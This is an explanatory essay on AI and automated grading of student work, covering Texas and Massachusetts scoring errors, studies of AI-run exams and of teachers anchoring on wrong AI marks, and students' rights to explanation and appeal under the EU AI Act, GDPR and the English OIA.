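These numbers mostly reflect decisions by school districts, so they are a poor measure of how many pupils or parents distrust the scores. Scores feed into the A–F ratings that Texas gives to schools and districts, and the state can take over a district if one of its schools fails five years in a row. A district therefore has a reason to ask for rescoring even if it thinks the software is no worse than a person. Dallas sent in 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% of the scores went up. At $50 for each test whose score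 did not rise, it would have owed about $176,000. Ben Jones, the principal of one Dallas high school, doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 of their own.

The raised scores don't show whether the software is inaccurate either. Suppose two equally good markers give different scores to 40% of answers, and the second is as likely to go higher as lower. Rescoring a random batch would raise 20% of the scores and lower 20%. Texas never lowers a score on review, so the public would see only the increases. Districts also choose which tests to send, and naturally pick those that look underscored.

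Software had originally scored 58% of the answers whose scores went up in 2026, and people had scored 42%. People score only about a quarter of all answers, so their scores were about twice as likely to go up as the software's. The software sends people the answers it finds hardest, so this doesn't prove that people are worse markers, but it weakens the idea that replacing the software with people would end the disputes.

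The best evidence of a scoring fault comes from third grade. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% came back with higher scores, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted. Ordinary disagreement between markers is unlikely to explain increases that large and common. The Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, said the rescoring results affected trust in the system. She wanted changes to the software and more assurance that it worked, but did not necessarily want to stop using it.

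A group of districts sued the state in 2024, partly over the automated scoring, and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister's opinion pointed out that rescoring shows whether the software and a person agree, but not necessarily which is right. A state education official told one superintendent that the score changes reflected the difficulty of judging writing and had nothing to do with automation. The superintendent accepted this but objected that the ratings system treats the scores as exact. If the state had published a margin of error with each score, the rescoring results might have been less of a shock.

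At Jones's school, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven pupils moved from failing English to passing. Some no longer had to take a remedial class, and one could stay in a basketball class. One pupil said, "I knew I should have passed. I worked so hard." The gap between the score this pupil expected and the one they first received was evidence of a mistake, although many pupils who are just as sure have failed for good reason.

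In September 2026, Texas gave about 27,200 pupils extra credit after experts reviewed very short typed answers, the Texas Tribune reported. A process separate from the automated scoring software had marked these answers. An agency spokesperson gave the example of a pupil who typed "ferst" instead of "first". About twice as many pupils gained from this review as from the rescoring requests that spring. The agency does the review every year, and it does not depend on anyone paying for an appeal.

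### An error that a teacher noticed in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, software gives the first score to essays in the state tests for grades 3 to 8, and trained people check 10% of them. In grade 10, software and a person each score every essay, according to *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025), from the state's education department (DESE).

In the summer of 2025, a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 MCAS essays. Briefly's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a summary of a Boston.com report, describes how a teacher in Lowell noticed odd scores in mid-July, while districts were checking preliminary results. A district official reread three essays. Two were off by one and two points, and the third had received 0 out of 7 when the official thought it deserved a 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated, rescored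 the affected essays and rechecked random batches of others. The problem was resolved by early August.

The summary also says that one or two pupils were affected in each of 145 districts. That would be fewer than 300 essays, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or count something else.

If all 1,400 essays were from grades 3 to 8 and the human checkers chose essays at random, they would have read about 140 of them. Those 140 would have been mixed in with tens of thousands of ordinary checks, in which people and software often differ by a point. This may explain why the routine checks missed something that a teacher spotted, since a teacher knows what to expect from each pupil and can tell when a score is absurd.

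The fault affected about one essay in 540. The coverage doesn't show whether the rest were scored well, and it contains almost nothing about how pupils reacted. The state published an explanation of its scoring procedure, including the human checks, but pupils couldn't tell from it whether their own essays had been scored wrongly.

### Examining students on their own code

Reports of students coming to accept an automated grader are rarer. *Explain Your Code*, by Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, describes an operating systems course that allowed its 247 students to write their programs with AI. An AI system then examined the students to find out whether they understood the code they had submitted. Each student sat at a locked-down computer in an empty room and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about specific lines of their own code.

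Three agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, ran the assessment. One asked the exam questions and made them harder or easier depending on the answers. Another graded the code without seeing the exam, and the third graded the exam transcript without direct access to the code. A fixed formula weighted the exam at 75% and the code at 25%. Students knew in advance that an AI would examine them, and they received their grade with written feedback the next day. They could appeal to a teaching assistant or ask to retake the exam.

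The researchers introduced the exam in stages. For the first exercise, one lecture group took the AI exam while the other had the course's usual automatic tests, which run a program and check its output. The groups then swapped, and both took the AI exam for the third exercise. Before the first exercise, students expected the automatic tests to reflect their understanding better than the AI would.

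| Exercise | Who took the AI exam | Median exam score | Ratings after the exam, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First group, new to it | 80 | Lower (36 students down, 23 up) |
| 2 | Second group, new to it | 81 | No clear change |
| 3 | Both groups, nearly all for the second time | 88 | Higher |

For the third exercise, the paper reports a matched-pairs rank correlation of 0.49 for 107 students but not how many students' ratings rose. The correlation means that when the changes are ranked by size, increases account for about three quarters of the sum of the ranks. Support for keeping some AI component in the grading also rose. The share of students who switched towards it was 16 percentage points higher than the share who switched away.

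Sarne and colleagues cautiously suggest that students became more accepting of the grading the second time because it was familiar. The marks may also explain the change, since ratings fell when the median was 80 and rose when it was 88, and students answered soon after seeing their grades. In the previous year's course, more than 60% of students had averaged exactly 100 over four exercises marked by automatic tests, so students who expected something similar might have been disappointed by an 80. Only about half of those who took the third exam completed both surveys, and they had scored higher than the rest. Students became more likely to think that the grade reflected their understanding, but their belief in the accuracy of the feedback didn't clearly rise.

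Some of the resistance had little to do with trust. In the university's own course evaluation, several students complained that the exam had replaced an easy part of a demanding course, and that they now had to spend time preparing and turning up. Others thought the exam was the right way to assess knowledge now that AI can write the code. A student can consider a grader accurate and still resent the extra work, and in a satisfaction questionnaire that resentment would look like distrust.

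The course also had an unusually lenient retake policy. Staff granted every request to retake an exam, and the last grade counted. Fifty-four students retook at least one exam, and their scores rose by a median of 11 points, partly because students mostly retook exams that had gone badly. Pupils in Texas have far less control over their scores, so the rise in acceptance might not carry over to a state test. No human examiners graded the same students, so it is unclear whether the students were right to trust the exam more. Their scores did correlate with their grades in the rest of their degree (a correlation of 0.42).

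Students filed 23 appeals over the three exercises. Staff upheld 16 of them at least in part, including all five that challenged the exam itself. Thirteen of the 23 came from a single mistake in the third exercise, where the agent that graded the code deducted points from 148 of 216 students for a fault in a file that the course staff had supplied. The deduction lowered the final grade by less than two points, which may be why so few students objected. Staff corrected the score of everyone affected, so at least 135 students got their points back without appealing.

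## Human checking, appeals and the legal right to a reason

Few of the students who were wrongly marked down in the Israeli course appealed. Yet students who accept AI grading usually do so only if a person checks the marks and they can challenge them, which fits the Melbourne students' preference for hybrid marking. Both safeguards depend on someone recognising a wrong mark and being willing to change it.

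### Checking a mark that is always wrong

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers do this. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece an exercise from their own subject, a student's five-part answer, a list of the correct parts, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw an answer with four correct parts, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single correct part, which deserved 2. The researchers also randomly varied whether the 5 was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's.

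Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers calculated how much of the error was left:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who kept the 5 would have a gap of 3, and one who corrected it completely would have a gap of 0.

| Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 is too harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
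| 2 (the 5 is too generous) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The study's main result is that, when a mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger if the mark was labelled as AI-generated. This is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The simple difference between the averages is 0.20, or about 14%, and it grows after accounting for teachers' subject, county, age, education and other factors. The range around the adjusted figure is about 8% to 36%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

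If few teachers went above 8, the student who deserved an 8 got about 6.6 when the 5 came from a colleague and 6.3 or 6.4 when it came from an AI. The AI label lowered the mark by two or three tenths, and starting from a wrong mark may have lowered it much more. The experiment can't show how much, because no group marked the exercise without seeing a 5. Some teachers may also have thought that four right parts out of five were worth less than 8.

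When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers defer to an AI when it is harsh but not when it is lenient. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the AI label made teachers slightly stricter with everyone. This would widen the gap for the student who deserved 8 and narrow it for the student who deserved 2, as the table shows. The range for the generous mark is wide enough to include a shift of the same size.

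The reasons for the effect are also unclear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark makes an AI look competent, and claim that the AI label raised perceived ability when the mark was harsh. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. They asked about ability only after teachers had chosen their marks. It does seem clear that a low opinion of AI didn't protect teachers from accepting its harsh mistakes. Megalokonomou says in Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

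Teachers might check grades better or worse in real marking than in this task. A lecturer checking an essay grade has no list of which parts are right, so they have less reason to be sure that a 5 is wrong. But the teachers in the experiment were answering a survey, and a lecturer might look harder when their own student is about to fail.

The result matters most to strong students. Both OpRaise and Kay and colleagues found that AI graders gave the best essays lower marks than people did. Strong essays are therefore the most likely to receive a harsh mark, the kind of error that teachers corrected less under an AI label. These students are also likely to notice and appeal, but an appeal may not help much if the person deciding it starts from the AI's mark, as the Greek teachers did.

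### Anchoring and the cost of avoiding it

Anchoring is the tendency of a reviewer's judgement to drift towards the mark already shown. *Principles of AI use in marking*, an Ofqual working paper published in January 2026, lists it as a risk whenever a person reviews AI marks. The paper also warns that people may be worse at checking a task than at doing it, especially when most of the material is correct and the process lets them skip the thinking. If an AI grader is right 19 times out of 20, a lecturer who approves every mark will also be right 19 times out of 20, and nothing will show which marks are wrong.

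Research in medicine supports the worry. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists, who study diseased tissue, shifted their judgements towards an AI's predictions whether or not the AI was accurate, and did so more under time pressure. Experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, but this could also lead them to ignore good advice. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seeing AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. A reviewer can therefore fail by agreeing too readily or by overruling a correct mark.

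According to Ofqual's paper, parallel marking avoids anchoring. The AI and a person each mark the work without seeing the other's mark, and if the marks differ by a lot, the work goes to a reviewer. Exam boards in England already do something similar with human examiners. They send some essays to a second examiner who doesn't know the first mark, and if the two marks are too far apart, a third examiner decides (Ofqual, 2018).

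The drawback is time. According to Ofqual's paper, even having a person review every AI mark brings no efficiency gain if the review is genuine. In the invented example below, a course has 200 essays, each taking 15 minutes to mark properly or 3 minutes to skim, and two markers disagree seriously about 40 of them.

| Arrangement | Staff time | Essays a person marks properly |
|---|---|---|
| One lecturer marks every essay | 50 hours | 200 |
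| AI marks; a lecturer skims every essay beside its mark | 10 hours | 0 |
| AI marks; a lecturer also marks 40 random essays without seeing the AI's marks | 10 hours | 40 |
| AI and a lecturer mark separately; a second lecturer marks the 40 disputed essays | 60 hours | 200 |
| Two lecturers mark separately; a third marks the 40 disputed essays | 110 hours | 200 |

Parallel marking takes longer than having one lecturer mark everything, and saves time only if the university would otherwise pay two people to mark each essay. Marking a sample properly takes as long as skimming every essay and gives a much better idea of how accurate the AI grader is. But 160 students then have no human reader, and if the AI does badly on the sample, the university has to decide whether to mark all the other essays again. No More Marking sells a version of sampling for mock exams, in which the AI marks every script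 and the company uses teachers' marks on a selected sample to adjust the AI's marks up or down.

At the time of the paper, Ofqual's rules did not allow AI to be the only marker of a regulated qualification, such as a GCSE. The paper adds that, without further investigation, an exam board could not show that a modern AI model had considered a student's whole answer and not just the first half. It considers AI promising for quality assurance, where it checks human marking. Some awarding bodies instead stress the assessor's responsibility. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence*, a guide for centres that mark its vocational qualifications, holds assessors fully accountable for their marks even when they use AI. A student then knows whom to complain to, but the Greek teachers were also responsible for their marks.

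### Giving the reviewer the AI's reasons

A reviewer who sees why the AI gave a 5 might spot a mistake sooner. But the explanation might also make a wrong mark more convincing, particularly if it misrepresents how the AI produced the mark.

The experiment that would help most, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, has no published results. In this registered trial, by the team behind the Greek study, some teachers see a one-sentence rationale beside the AI's grade. According to the October 2025 registry entry, the researchers planned to recruit 1,500 teachers and finish collecting data in November 2025. In a second registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, teachers get a chatbot while they mark a real student's script. Its registry entry still lists it as in development.

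When results arrive, the share of AI grades that teachers accept won't be enough to judge whether a rationale helps. Suppose that an AI gives 100 grades, of which 80 are right. Without a rationale, teachers keep 80% of the right grades and 50% of the wrong ones. With a rationale, they keep 90% of the right grades and 60% of the wrong ones. If changing a right grade always makes it wrong and changing a wrong grade always corrects it, the rationale reduces the number of wrong final grades from 26 to 20. But the number of students left with an error that the AI made rises from 10 to 12, so the human check has become a weaker safeguard against the AI's errors.

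Until then, the best evidence comes from small studies of what markers say. In *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, Keulemans, Meller and colleagues showed seven teaching assistants at KU Leuven in Belgium a prototype in which GPT-4o proposed a score and wrote a reason for each rubric criterion. The screen also showed how certain each score was and how closely past AI scores had matched human ones. The teaching assistants had to accept or edit every score by hand, which was meant to discourage careless approval.

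Four of the seven worried about the workload because the reasons, though each was short, together meant that "you need to read a lot more", as one assistant put it. Another said of the scores for language and referencing style that "You can almost blindly accept it". The screen showed accuracy figures, but those who favoured AI for such criteria kept that view even after learning that the AI agreed with human markers less on language than on content. One assistant wanted the teacher to mark first, and the designers are considering a version that can hide the AI's score, which would bring it close to parallel marking.

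Teachers who use such tools in class describe their own checking more favourably. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), an engineering teacher compared the software to a new teaching assistant whose first pass the teacher reviews before deciding the grade. Many teachers considered this supervision essential, and they reported that students did not accept the AI's feedback passively either. These accounts don't show how many errors the teachers caught, and the Greek teachers would probably have described themselves as careful too.

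### What EU law gives a student

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples. A system that proposes grades for work that counts towards a final evaluation is high-risk, even if a teacher makes the decision. So is a learning assistant that gives feedback during a course, if a teacher later uses its reports to help decide grades. A pronunciation tool is not high-risk if nobody uses its output for grading. A tool that looks for anomalies in grades teachers have already given is exempt if a person investigates the anomalies. The same grader could therefore be high-risk when it marks the final version of the bus essay but not when it comments on a draft.

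For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires the developer to supply enough information for a school to interpret the output, and Article 14 requires the system to allow effective human oversight. The Act expects overseers to be aware that they may rely too much on the system. The Greek experiment suggests that this awareness may not be enough, since teachers who were sceptical of AI still left its harsh marks closer to 5. Schools that use a high-risk system to help make decisions about people must also tell them, so a student would at least learn where a proposed grade came from.

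These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this date applies to education. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period, so the rules could apply to older AI graders even later.

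Article 86 contains the right that matters most to a disappointed student. A person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Failing a degree would probably qualify, but a single 6 out of 10 in a course with many assignments might not. Students probably can't rely on this right before December 2027. Article 86 is outside Chapter III, so the postponement doesn't obviously cover it, but it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which is in Chapter III.

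The Act also leaves open how detailed the explanation must be, as Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck (2026) point out in *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems*. They distinguish global explanations, which describe how a system behaves overall, from local ones, which deal with a single result, so a procedural explanation is global and a scoring reason is local. They argue that relying on only one kind is only partial compliance, because a grader can be fair on average and still treat one student unfairly. A school that wants to do the minimum might still send every student the same explanation.

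Local explanations can also cause problems in an appeal. LIME, a common method for estimating which words influenced a score, uses random variations of the text, so a student who asks twice about the same essay might receive two different reasons.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed, the student can usually ask for human intervention, argue their case and contest the result, and is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. But Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck note that a grade generally falls outside Article 22 once a teacher formally confirms it. A teacher who approves a grade with a quick click could therefore remove the student's right to a proper human review.

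The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this gap somewhat. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. If courts applied this reasoning to grading, Article 22 might still cover a grade even when a lecturer approved nearly every proposed mark. In 2017 the same court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, which people have a right to see. A student might use this ruling to ask for the AI's comments and original mark, if the university kept them.

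### Academic judgement in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales who have completed their university's complaints process can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA cannot consider any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement, which it defines as a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential. It therefore cannot decide whether a 58 should have been a 62, but it can look at whether the university followed its procedures and treated the student fairly.

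Dickinson argues in Wonkhe that universities could lose this protection if they use AI carelessly. It exists because an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. If the AI chose the mark and the lecturer only signed it off, there may be no expert view to protect, and "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact that the OIA can investigate. Dickinson adds that a first pass by AI saves money only if the lecturer doesn't redo the thinking, and in that case the mark is no longer the lecturer's judgement.

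In a case that the OIA summarised in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to an AI detector's result. If AI had officially been part of the marking, the marker would have had to explain what they did after seeing its mark.

The argument is persuasive for a lecturer who approves 200 marks in 20 minutes, but weaker for one who reads an essay, considers the AI's 58 and agrees. That lecturer has formed a view, even if the 58 influenced it. Human second markers often see the first mark too, and the result is still academic judgement, although in their case the first marker was also an expert. The 2025 case didn't settle how much human checking is needed for a mark to count as academic judgement, because the university said that no AI had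 been involved. To be safe, a university would need records showing that somebody read the work, and the strongest evidence would be a mark that the lecturer entered before seeing the AI's.

### Using the rights to question one score

Suppose the student whose bus essay scored 6 out of 10 wants to know why it received 1 out of 4 for evidence, and the grade is serious enough for each of these rights to apply.

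| Right | What the student could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 (probably from December 2027) | That an AI proposed the 6, what the lecturer did with it, and that weak evidence was the main reason | Whether weak evidence really produced the 1, or the essay's length did |
| GDPR, Article 22 | How the grader works in general, and what a person thinks of the grade | Probably everything, if a lecturer had already confirmed the grade |
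| GDPR, access to personal data | The marks and comments on record, perhaps including the AI's | Any reason that nobody wrote down |
| Complaint to the OIA | Whether an academic marked the essay and the university followed its rules | Whether the essay deserved more than a 6 |

One objection is that human markers can't fully explain their marks either, and nobody expects a lecturer to prove that an essay's length had no influence. Ofqual's paper discusses a reply by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who accepts that individual judges are opaque and biased but points out that institutions have procedures designed to catch these problems. In marking, these include training, agreed mark schemes and second markers. On this view, an AI grader's explanations don't need to be better than a person's, but its marks do need comparable checks, which a lecturer skimming them does not provide.

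None of the rights in the table guarantees a fresh mark from someone who hasn't seen the first one, which would be the most direct way to find out whether the 6 was wrong. Universities could limit the work by offering this only on appeal. If 10 of the 200 students in the invented course appealed, marking their essays again would take two and a half hours. Appeals wouldn't help students who didn't realise their mark was wrong, so a university would also need to mark a random sample of essays.
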